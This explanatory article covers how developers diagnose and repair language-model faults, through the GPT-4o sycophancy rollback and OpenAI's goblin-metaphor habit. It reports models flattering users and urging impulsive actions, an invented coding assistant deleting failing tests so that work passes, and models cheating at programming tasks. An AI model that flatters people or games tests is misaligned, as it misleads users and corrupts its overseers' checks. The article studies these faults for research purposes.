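# Diagnosing a model failure versus knowing how to fix it safely

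## What it means to diagnose a model failure and to repair it

Diagnosing an AI model's failure means finding what causes it. Repairing it means making a change meant to stop it, from adding one instruction to fully retraining the model. In conventional software, a programmer who has found the faulty line can usually rewrite it and leave the rest of the program as it was. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have no such line because their behaviour comes from training. A change that removes one fault can unintentionally alter other behaviour, which is called a side effect. A side effect that makes the model worse at something it used to do well is called a regression.

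### How training produces behaviour

Developers train an assistant in stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a vast body of general text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. As *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) sets out, this stage adjusts the model's weights θ, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, so as to maximise

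Σₜ log P_θ(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎),

where xₜ is the token at position t and x₍<ₜ₎ is everything before it. The result has broad knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions.

Post-training turns this model into an assistant. It starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The model is still trained to predict tokens, but only those in the answer. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, the developer's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

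The score usually combines several reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of what the company's signals are meant to measure: whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. In the simplest arrangement, the score is a weighted sum, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, where each r is a signal and each w is its weight. When two signals favour different answers, their relative weights determine which answer scores higher. Adding a new signal can therefore reduce the influence of every older one, even if nobody changes the older ones.

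In practice, the training stages can repeat. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the recipe for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, as fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on the best outputs of the previous round, and then reinforcement learning again. Bad behavior from one round can therefore end up in the example answers for the next.

All these stages adjust the same weights, and developers do not reserve separate parts of the network for manners and arithmetic. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) described the consequence in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They argued that a trained system weighs its inputs together, so changing one input, the learning settings or the choice of data can shift the importance of all the other inputs. They were writing about Google's prediction systems, well before chat assistants.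 One remedy they considered was splitting a problem among separate models, which is of little use to a developer who wants one network to do everything.

Links between behaviours can also be hidden. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two open models on documents about fictitious characters, each with two unrelated habits. One character, Ducky, explained science like a playful rubber duck and also discouraged human friendships. After this training, the models showed almost no trace of either habit. The researchers then fine-tuned them on answers that displayed only one habit, which for Ducky was the rubber-duck style. The other habit also appeared, in 23 to 93 percent of test answers across three characters and both models. The same fine-tuning did not produce the second habit in models that had never seen the documents. Because the researchers planted these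 links deliberately, the experiment does not estimate how common they are in commercial models, but it shows that ordinary testing before the fine-tuning would have missed them.

### Three depths of diagnosis

Take an invented case, a coding assistant that sometimes deletes a failing test instead of correcting the program.

An engineer might find that the model deletes tests mainly when the user mentions a deadline. This identifies the trigger, the kind of input that brings out the fault, and requires only the ability to run the model many times. A researcher with access to the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer, might identify the internal mechanism by finding a pattern that precedes each deletion and showing that suppressing the pattern prevents the deletion. The developer might then discover the training cause, such as a reward signal that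 counted passing tests without checking that all the tests were still there. Finding the training cause requires records of the training and often the means to repeat part of it without the suspected cause. When the suspect is data, tracing a behaviour back to particular examples is called data attribution. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) started from three rival explanations of the training cause of a single failure.

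A correct diagnosis at one depth can leave the others unknown. Knowing that a deadline triggers the failure does not reveal the faulty reward signal. Even with complete access to the training data, the cause may not be easy to find. Hahm and colleagues linked a habit A to a habit B in one set of documents and B to a habit C in another. Later fine-tuning on A alone brought out C in 64 to 100 percent of answers. No single document mentioned both A and C, so searching the documents one by one would not have revealed the link between them.

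How much internal access a diagnosis needs depends on the fault. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied what each could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than internal access in estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently. Internal access was decisive in catching a developer who had swapped in the response to a different input. In detecting lies told by four large language models, only the first layer of internal access was crucial. None of these detection tasks involved changing the model afterwards.

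### Kinds of repair

Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, count 48 ways of modifying a trained model. For stopping a misbehaviour, six kinds of repair matter most, here from the least invasive to the most:

| Repair | What changes | What the repairer must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt patch | An instruction joins the standing text that precedes every conversation | Control of that text |
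| Output filter | A separate classifier blocks certain requests or answers | Control of the service, and examples of the fault |
| Rollback | An earlier version of the model goes back into service | The saved weights of that version |
| Weight edit | A calculation picks out and alters a small set of weights | The weights, and a location for the fault inside them |
| Further fine-tuning | More training shifts many or all of the weights | The weights, new examples or rewards, and computing power |
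| Removal and retraining | The developer takes out the data or reward that taught the fault and trains again | The training cause, the rest of the training recipe, a starting point from before the fault, and a great deal of computing power |

A prompt patch doesn't change a model's weights, and an operator can withdraw it in minutes, but it can still have side effects. When Hahm and colleagues instructed their document-trained models to show one of a character's two habits, the other habit appeared in 45 to 56 percent of answers.

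Output filters do not change the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights, but Fable has stricter safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable's classifiers also block some harmless requests.

A rollback needs no diagnosis. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 while it was still working out what had gone wrong. But a rollback also discards whatever the update had improved, and it is possible only if someone has kept the old weights. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model it has deployed, except in extreme cases such as a legal order to delete them.

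Weight edits change parts of the model that all its behaviours share. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) tested patches that change 16 neurons in a code-writing model for each token of the corrected answer. After one problem was repaired, a text-similarity score on other programming problems fell by 0.14 and 2.03 percent for the large models and by 4.11 percent for a small one, where 16 neurons are a larger share of the network. Activation steering, a related technique, leaves the weights unchanged and adds a fixed adjustment to the activations while the model runs. *PatchBench* (2026) used it on models that had answered harmful requests. The steering methods that best stopped the models from answering similar requests often made them refuse harmless requests on related subjects too, though a few methods balanced the two better.

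The effort a repair takes is a poor guide to how much it disturbs the model. In its guidelines, the European Commission measures the modification of a general-purpose model by the computing power used, with a threshold at one third of what the original training used. Afdideh and colleagues report an objection from the scholars Hacker and Holweg that edits and steering can change behaviour substantially with almost no computing power.

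### The question a diagnosis leaves open

To diagnose a model failure is to find what caused the misbehaviour. Repairing it safely also requires knowing what else the proposed repair would change.

Diagnosis concerns one behaviour, B, that somebody has already noticed. An experiment can settle the diagnosis by removing the suspected cause and checking whether B stops. A repair, R, is safe only if its effect on every other behaviour that matters is acceptable, including behaviours nobody has listed. One unacceptable change is enough to show that R is unsafe, but no finite number of passed tests proves that it is safe.

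Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose, as an invented example, that the coding assistant has 1,000 behaviours its users care about, that a repair shifts 3 of them for the worse, and that the developer's test suite covers 200 of the 1,000, picked at random. The chance that the suite misses all three is

(800/1000) × (799/999) × (798/998) ≈ 0.51.

So the developer has about a 51 percent chance of seeing a clean result, and the chance of catching all three is below 1 percent. To get the risk of a falsely clean result below 5 percent, the suite would have to cover 631 of the 1,000 behaviours. These figures are optimistic because they assume that someone can list the behaviours, that every test works perfectly, and that the tests are chosen at random, whereas real test suites cover what their builders already worry about.

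Widespread side effects are much easier to notice. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three small open models towards one behaviour at a time and scored the results on a list of 67 behaviours. Each intervention changed roughly 22 to 33 others. When a third of the list changes, testing ten behaviours at random would miss every change only about 1 percent of the time. But detecting some side effects does not identify the rest, and the common shortcut of assuming that similar steering directions have similar effects failed here. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, while steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

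Instead of checking a fixed list, researchers can compare a model's answers before and after a change and look for any differences. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) had both versions of a model write long answers to the same prompts. One language model then proposed descriptions of how the two sets of answers differed, and another tested each description on new answers without being told which version had written them. The method found unexpected changes in a Llama model after ten edits to individual facts. The edited version drifted into the politics of Albania and the Soviet Union, apparently because some of the edited facts concerned those places, and it more often justified harm or deception. A standard benchmark of yes-or-no questions had shown almost no change.

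The choice of prompts still limited what the method could find. It found no differences on a second model, which other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, when the prompts were about personality and values. When the prompts asked for completions about people and things, it confirmed about 10 of 50 proposed differences, most of them mild losses of accuracy or detail.

### Three candidate answers

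Repairing a model safely may require knowledge of the developer's pipeline: the training data, the reward signals and their relative weights, the order of the stages, and the attempts that failed. Someone who removes a reward signal without knowing what other behavior it supported is guessing at the effects. Outsiders have little of this knowledge. Anthropic's public account of how it trained Fable 5.1 gives only broad categories of data and one sentence on the aim of post-training. But developers have this knowledge and still ship faults. OpenAI wrote after the GPT-4o episode that "Our evals won't catch everything", and Anthropic calls its own training methods "imperfect and imprecise". Pipeline knowledge is evidently not sufficient for safe repair, though it may still be necessary.

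Another possibility is that safe repair needs access that a developer could share, such as the weights or a breakdown of the training data. Ong and colleagues used only a model's weights and its unsteered text to forecast whether steering would strengthen or weaken other behaviours, and they were right in 68 to 78 percent of the cases their method flagged. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) describes a way to detect the side effects of fine-tuning without seeing the fine-tuning data, with up to 95 percent accuracy. Developers currently share little of this access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside evaluators rarely if ever receive training data, model internals or even basic documentation of the training. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes a level of access that includes detailed breakdowns of the datasets, but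 acknowledges that this probably goes beyond anything yet tried. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only outside investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days on seven agreed questions. Goyal and colleagues point out that the researchers could not query the main model involved.

The last candidate is that nobody can predict side effects well enough, so the only way to judge a repair is to test the model afterwards. The forecasts by Ong and colleagues are evidence against the strongest version of this view, but they cover a fixed list of behaviours, in small models, for one technique that involves no retraining. If the view is right, safe repair depends more on broad tests than on knowledge of the pipeline, and an outsider with better tests than the developer's could be the better judge of whether a repair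 is safe.

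## The GPT-4o sycophancy update, rolled back before its cause was known

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. Its answers favored pleasing users over honesty and good advice. OpenAI decided to withdraw the update before it investigated the cause.

### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI says the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), gives one of the milder examples. A user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good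 business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

Late on Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI applied a prompt patch that quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours, partly because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI had decided on Sunday to revert, and the teams that work on ChatGPT met on Monday to find out what had gone wrong.

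### The tentative diagnosis

In its brief first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that the update was meant to improve the model's default personality and that the company had paid too much attention to short-term user feedback. It published a longer account on 2 May.

The update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, better memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and users sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

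An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 10 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes adds 4 points to the flattering answer. The honest answer still wins by 6 points with any one change and by 2 with any two. With all three, the flattering answer wins by 2, and reinforcement learning starts to teach flattery. An engineer who tries the changes one at a time sees the honest answer win every time. The changes don't have to affect one another in any complicated way, as long as they all favor the flattering answer.

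Testing every combination of changes soon becomes impractical because each combination needs its own training run, and three changes make 7 combinations while ten make 1,023. The alternative is to test the finished model with all the changes in it, as OpenAI did, but this catches sycophancy only if some part of the test measures it.

Even a correct diagnosis of this kind does not help much in choosing a repair. In the example, removing any one of the three changes would stop the flattery, and so would giving the main signal enough extra weight. But removing one change would give up the improved memory, removing another would give up the fresher data, and a heavier main signal would weaken all the other signals.

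OpenAI was not very sure of its diagnosis. It called the diagnosis an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more simply that the company had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. The two accounts are compatible, but they suggest different repairs, since the simpler one implicates a single signal. One way to decide between them would be to retrain the model without the thumbs signal and with everything else unchanged, then do the same for each of the other changes. Neither account mentions such an experiment, which only OpenAI could have run because nobody else had the reward signals or their weights.

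### Why the update passed its checks

The new model generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. It also generally did well in A/B tests, in which OpenAI gave the new model to a small share of users and compared their ratings and habits with everyone else's. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Poor results on the safety evaluations could block a launch, but those evaluations mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

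The A/B tests were a poor check for sycophancy because they relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new reward signal used the same kind of data, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on the tests. Engineers had produced many versions of the update, narrowed them to a handful by intelligence and safety scores, and then tried those on users. The tests may even have made the sycophancy worse, because choosing the version that users like best tends to favour a flattering model, even if no reward signal does.

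Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch reported that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But according to the newspaper, three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem before the release. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a sycophancy test, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

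OpenAI released the update because its metrics were good, despite testers' concerns, and later called this "the wrong call". It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch checks and to treat behavioural faults as reasons to block a release, even when testers' impressions are the only evidence.

### What the rollback needed, and what it left in place

To roll back the update, OpenAI needed the saved weights of the previous version and had to know that the fault had arrived with the update, which the timing of the complaints showed. It did not need to know whether the thumbs signal, the memory or the fresher data was responsible, because the rollback removed all of them.

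The old version also had an advantage over any newly trained fix, because OpenAI already knew a good deal about how it behaved. It had been in service since late March, in a product with some 500 million weekly users. A new fix would have had to go through the same checks that had just missed the fault. OpenAI was still testing other fixes when it announced the rollback.

But the March version had the fault too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the version OpenAI had just restored. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose the March update's gains in maths, science and coding. The older a fault is, the more such gains a developer loses by rolling back past it. A developer cannot roll back to a clean version if every stored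 version has the fault, and it cannot safely build the next model on a fault it has not yet explained, as OpenAI later found with the goblin habit in its GPT-5 models.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) measured sycophancy in 13 saved versions of open models from five families, ranging from base models, which have had no post-training, to released assistants. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt. Dropping a correct answer because the user objected was largely absent from the base models but present in every post-trained version. If commercial models are similar, rolling back from one assistant to an earlier one can reduce sycophancy but cannot eliminate either behaviour. The experts Fortune (2025) consulted after the incident likewise expected targeted interventions to bring only small gains, and a full solution to require larger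 changes to how developers train models.

### Training a model to be warm

OpenAI's diagnosis concerns reward signals, but changing a model's tone can produce a similar fault without any reward signal. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute published evidence of this in Nature in April 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026). The details below come from the preprint.

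In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots and had the chatbots' answers rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They used supervised fine-tuning to train five models (two sizes of Llama, a Mistral, a Qwen and GPT-4o itself) on the rewritten answers, then asked the original and the warm models questions with checkable answers.

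The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. Error rates started between 4 and 35 percent and rose by 7.43 points on average. Both the preprint and Oxford's summary of the Nature article lead with a larger figure, 10 to 30 points. All four averages are below 10, so that range presumably describes the models and conditions with the largest effects.

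The gap between the warm models and the originals also varied with what users wrote. When users stated a false belief along with their question (such as "I think the answer is London" when asking for the capital of France), the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. When users expressed sadness, the gap was 11.9 points, compared with 6.8 for the same questions without any personal remark.

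The researchers tested several other explanations. Fine-tuning might have damaged the models overall, but their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except for a drop in the smallest model's score on one test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their answers were shorter, but after correcting for length, their error rate was still 6.99 points higher. In the most convincing check, the researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. So the warm style, rather than fine-tuning itself, caused the loss of accuracy.

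OpenAI had set out to improve GPT-4o's personality with the April update, and the Oxford result suggests that this work could have contributed directly to the sycophancy, regardless of the thumbs signal's effect. If so, removing the signal would have only partly fixed the problem. The result also helps to explain how a model can pass good offline evaluations and still be sycophantic, since the warm models' scores on ordinary benchmarks barely changed either.

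Changing a model's tone through its prompt can also make it less accurate. When Ibrahim and colleagues used prompts alone to make two models warmer, accuracy fell again, though the drop was smaller and less consistent than with training. When the question included a false belief, errors rose by as much as 14 points in one model and 12 in the other. Developers who edit a system prompt to adjust tone should therefore also check that the answers are accurate.

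### Sycophancy in OpenAI's later models

OpenAI trained GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, to be less sycophantic. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that prompt changes are easy to make but have less effect than changes in post-training. OpenAI scored the model's answers for sycophancy on conversations typical of real use, and used the score as a reward signal. This fix didn't depend on the diagnosis of the April update either, because it discourages flattery whatever the cause. But only someone who controls the training can apply it.

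On OpenAI's fixed test set for sycophancy, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. The test messages and the training conversations both resembled real traffic, so the test set was not very independent of the training data. Early measurements on live traffic are better evidence. In those, the fast model was sycophantic 69 percent less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75 percent less often with paying users.

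The side effects are harder to judge. The same fast model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on tests of threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, though OpenAI's reviewers considered the sexual content low in severity. GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in so many ways that nobody can attribute these regressions to the sycophancy signal. Doing so would require comparing GPT-5 with a second version trained identically but without that signal.

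Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt that they had lost a friend. Within weeks, OpenAI made it warmer, adding phrases such as "Good question", and announced that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy". Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* pointed out that the company had not explained how praising a user's question differs from sycophancy. The Oxford study suggests also checking factual accuracy on questions where the user has expressed no opinion, because a warmer model can make more errors there too, and a sycophancy test could miss them.

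Since then OpenAI has put more of its published testing into a related problem, users' emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the models it released that August, has no section on sycophancy but does include simulated conversations with emotionally reliant users. In these, 96.1 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages complied with OpenAI's policy, compared with 98.9 percent for the model it replaced. OpenAI considers the two rates comparable, and it saw no increase in such problems in live trials. Emotional reliance is different from sycophancy, though, because a chatbot can discourage a lonely user from depending on it and still agree with that user's false claims.

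Sycophancy may be getting worse across the industry. Stanford researchers followed the known weaknesses of language models over several years, Vladimir Gubailovsky reported in the Russian magazine TechInsider. They found that nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, but three had become worse, including the tendency to agree with the user.

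## The goblin habit in GPT-5 models, whose cause was found too late for the next model

From late 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 models used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often, whatever the subject. The habit did little harm, but OpenAI traced it much further than GPT-4o's sycophancy, down to one reward signal and a set of fine-tuning examples. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026, describes the investigation. By then GPT-5.5 had the habit as well, because OpenAI had started training that model before finding the cause.

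### From a word count to a reward signal

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company was checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include both words in the check. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI did not find this alarming at the time.

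Mentions jumped again with GPT-5.4, a few months later, and this time OpenAI investigated their source. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which added a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation). The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality asked for an enthusiastic mentor who undercuts pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions. Its responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as ChatGPT's other responses. OpenAI reasoned that a trend picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly.

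The playful prompt explained some of the goblin metaphors, but not why they became more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI began to suspect the training behind the personality. The company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited.

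Both groups of answers came from the same tasks, so the subject matter cannot explain the gap. But the answers that mentioned creatures may also have been more playful in other ways. If so, the signal was rewarding playfulness, and the goblins were a side effect. Replacing only the creature word in an answer and scoring it again would distinguish between the two explanations. OpenAI does not describe such a test.

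Goblins also appeared outside the Nerdy personality, where OpenAI had never applied this reward. The company counted goblin mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. As an invented example, mentions might go from 5 to 10 percent of answers with the prompt and from 0.1 to 0.2 percent without it. A habit can therefore spread to the whole model and still look specific to one personality in the raw counts.

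### How reused answers carry a habit forward

All of ChatGPT's personalities share one set of weights, so some spillover from the Nerdy reward is unsurprising. OpenAI thinks reusing the model's own answers made the spillover worse. Playful answers score well, and some mention goblins, so the model learns to mention them more often. OpenAI then uses some of the model's answers for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model even more likely to mention goblins, now without any reward for doing so. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing the two words.

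A simplified calculation shows how such a loop behaves. Let p be the share of a model's answers that mention goblins, g the factor by which the reward raises that share, and λ the share of the next model's fine-tuning examples that come from the old model's answers. If the remaining examples contain no goblins, and fine-tuning reproduces the frequencies in its data, the next model starts at

p′ = λ g p.

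With the invented values λ = 0.5 and g = 3, each model mentions goblins 1.5 times as often as the one before, and after five rounds the rate is 7.6 times the original. If the developer removes the reward, g falls to 1, but the rate only halves with each model. Answers collected before the removal still reflect g = 3, so the first model trained on them can mention goblins more often again unless the developer also cleans the data.

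The goblin habit increased again from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, although OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5. This fits the loop but does not prove it, because OpenAI has not said whether GPT-5.5's training still included the Nerdy reward.

### Whether the Nerdy reward explains everything

OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may be older than GPT-5.1. One user, Ace Linguist (2026), searched old chats and found "gremlin" in a conversation with GPT-4o from 23 November 2024, then frequently in March and April 2025. "Goblin" first appeared on 27 March 2025. One person's chats are weak evidence, but if they are typical, the Nerdy reward amplified a habit that the models already had, and the original source of that habit is still unknown.

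OpenAI's evidence for the spread is also indirect. Two rates rose together during training, but something else could have raised both. The company writes only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training. A training run without the suspect reward would be a much stronger test, as it would be for GPT-4o's thumbs signal.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied how the habit spreads in a small experiment inspired by OpenAI's account. They fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on generated answers that always mentioned a goblin. Each training run used a single system prompt, and the researchers then counted goblins under many other prompts. How far the habit spread depended heavily on the training prompt. When Qwen was trained under "You are a helpful assistant", goblins appeared in 56 percent of answers under that prompt and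 39 percent under others. When the training prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, where the goblin rate was about 62 percentage points higher than under the rest.

Their explanation is that a model has a default character that influences its behaviour under every prompt. Training under a prompt that evokes something close to this default changes the shared character, while training under an unusual prompt mainly changes behaviour under that prompt. They measured closeness from the model's activations before any fine-tuning. Across fifteen training prompts and four habits, habits tended to spread less widely when the training prompt was further from the default (average correlation 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama).

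The effect of training under a persona prompt also depended on the model's earlier training. A model that had learned the goblin habit only under that prompt mentioned goblins in only 0.4 percent of answers outside it. The researchers first trained another copy on goblins with no system prompt, which brought its rate outside the persona prompt to 46 percent. The same persona training then raised that rate by about 22 points, to 68 percent.

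If OpenAI's models work the same way, the effect of the Nerdy reward might have stayed largely within the Nerdy personality had goblins not already been part of the default style, whether from an older habit or from reused answers. The comparison is loose, because these small models learned goblins by imitation, whereas OpenAI's learned them from rewards. In Zhao and colleagues' one reinforcement-learning experiment, on cheating at programming tasks, the cheating spread to every prompt they tried. Still, the imitation result suggests that predicting how far a rewarded habit will spread requires knowing what the model had already learned as well as what was rewarded.

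### How far outsiders got

People outside OpenAI could measure the habit by counting words in a large enough sample of answers. Arena, a site where people compare competing models, plotted how often successive GPT models used "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll" in its own traffic, and confirmed the habit before OpenAI explained it. While ChatGPT still offered the Nerdy personality, an outsider could also have put the same questions to each personality and compared the rates. That comparison would have pointed to Nerdy, although only OpenAI could measure what share of all ChatGPT's uses of "goblin" came from it.

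Small tests could easily miss the habit. Shortly before OpenAI published its explanation, a forum user spent about an hour trying to reproduce it and reported the results in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*. Asked ten times for a favourite word beginning with g and ending with n, GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times and GPT-5.5 never did. When asked an open question about fantasy and adventure, five models in two set-ups mentioned goblins in 2 of 100 answers. The user concluded that the evidence leaned against a side effect of training on human feedback as the cause, and slightly towards coding personas.

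The blogger Scott Alexander came closer when he guessed that a couple of human raters had liked goblin imagery and that training had given their taste too much weight. OpenAI did find that a reward was at fault, but it has not said that human raters were behind it.

The forum test failed partly because it asked for single-word answers, which left no room for the metaphors where the habit showed up. The samples were also small. If one answer in a hundred mentions a goblin, a sample of ten answers will contain no mention about 90 percent of the time.

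Even a very large sample of answers would not have revealed the cause. To find the Nerdy reward, OpenAI needed the scores that its reward signals gave to answers written during training. It also needed samples from successive points in training to see the habit rise with and without the prompt. Finding the goblin answers that had been reused for fine-tuning required access to the fine-tuning data. A keyword search was enough to find them because the habit involved a specific word. Tracing a habit not tied to particular words would require data attribution tools.

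Outside researchers cannot inspect the training stages of closed models, so they use open models to look for the source of verbal habits. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) found the phrase "rather than" about seven times as often in 2026 preprints as in those from 2019, and even more often in papers written by GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models. It then tested an open model to see which training stage might add the phrase, and found it no more common after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. *Not X, but When* (2026) looked for the source of a Mandarin writing tic in the training stages of models and in public preference data. Such work can suggest where a habit comes from, but it cannot identify the reward signal responsible in a closed model.

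### Retiring the personality, removing the reward, filtering the data

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after launching GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.4's reasoning version then mentioned goblins less. Retiring the personality did not change the model's weights. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions would have fallen by about two thirds, and the goblins in ordinary answers would have remained. OpenAI needed only the comparison between personalities to make this decision, but users who liked Nerdy lost that personality.

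For future training, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins. It could do this with little loss because it had retired the personality and no longer needed a signal to teach that style. A developer who wanted to keep a playful personality would have had to redesign the reward or stop its effects from spreading.

Zhao and colleagues tested a way to stop the spread. While the model learns a habit under one prompt, their method penalises any change in its behaviour when there is no system prompt. The quantity that training minimises becomes

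L(θ) = L_task(θ) + E_x [ D_KL( f₀(· | x) ‖ f_θ(· | x) ) ],

where L_task is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, f₀ is the model before this training, f_θ is the model in training, and x is a user's message with no system prompt. D_KL measures how far the new model's probabilities for each answer have moved from the old one's. With the penalty, Qwen's goblin rate under other prompts fell from 39.4 to 4.5 percent, and under the training prompt it rose slightly, from 56 to 61 percent. The method depends on a clean starting model. If f₀ already mentions goblins by default, the penalty helps to preserve them.

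OpenAI also filtered creature words out of its training data, which needed more judgement. Searching only for "goblin" and "gremlin" would have missed part of the habit, since further investigation turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Frogs also looked suspicious, but most uses of the word turned out to be legitimate. Filtering out every mention of frogs would have removed good answers about biology or cooking along with a few bad metaphors. Even for "pigeon", which was part of the habit, a crude filter would delete mathematical proofs that use the pigeonhole principle. OpenAI has not published how it told good uses from bad, how many examples it removed, or whether it checked what else the filtering changed.

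### The prompt patch for GPT-5.5

None of this helped GPT-5.5, which was already in training. Employees who tested it in Codex noticed the goblins immediately. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked it to draw a unicorn in text characters. The result looked a lot more like a goblin, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

Once OpenAI knew the cause, it could in principle have cleaned the data and retrained GPT-5.5, but it added a line to Codex's instructions instead. The line, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on 28 April, tells the model not to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or any other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The ban is much broader than the fault and relies on the model to judge what is relevant.

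Arena had no such instruction on its site, so visitors there saw GPT-5.5's goblin habit. Even with an instruction, a model may still show some of the behavior it learned in training. After Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to accept every harmful request, adding a system prompt with an instruction to refuse them reduced acceptance from 100 to 26 percent. The original model accepted none with the same prompt.

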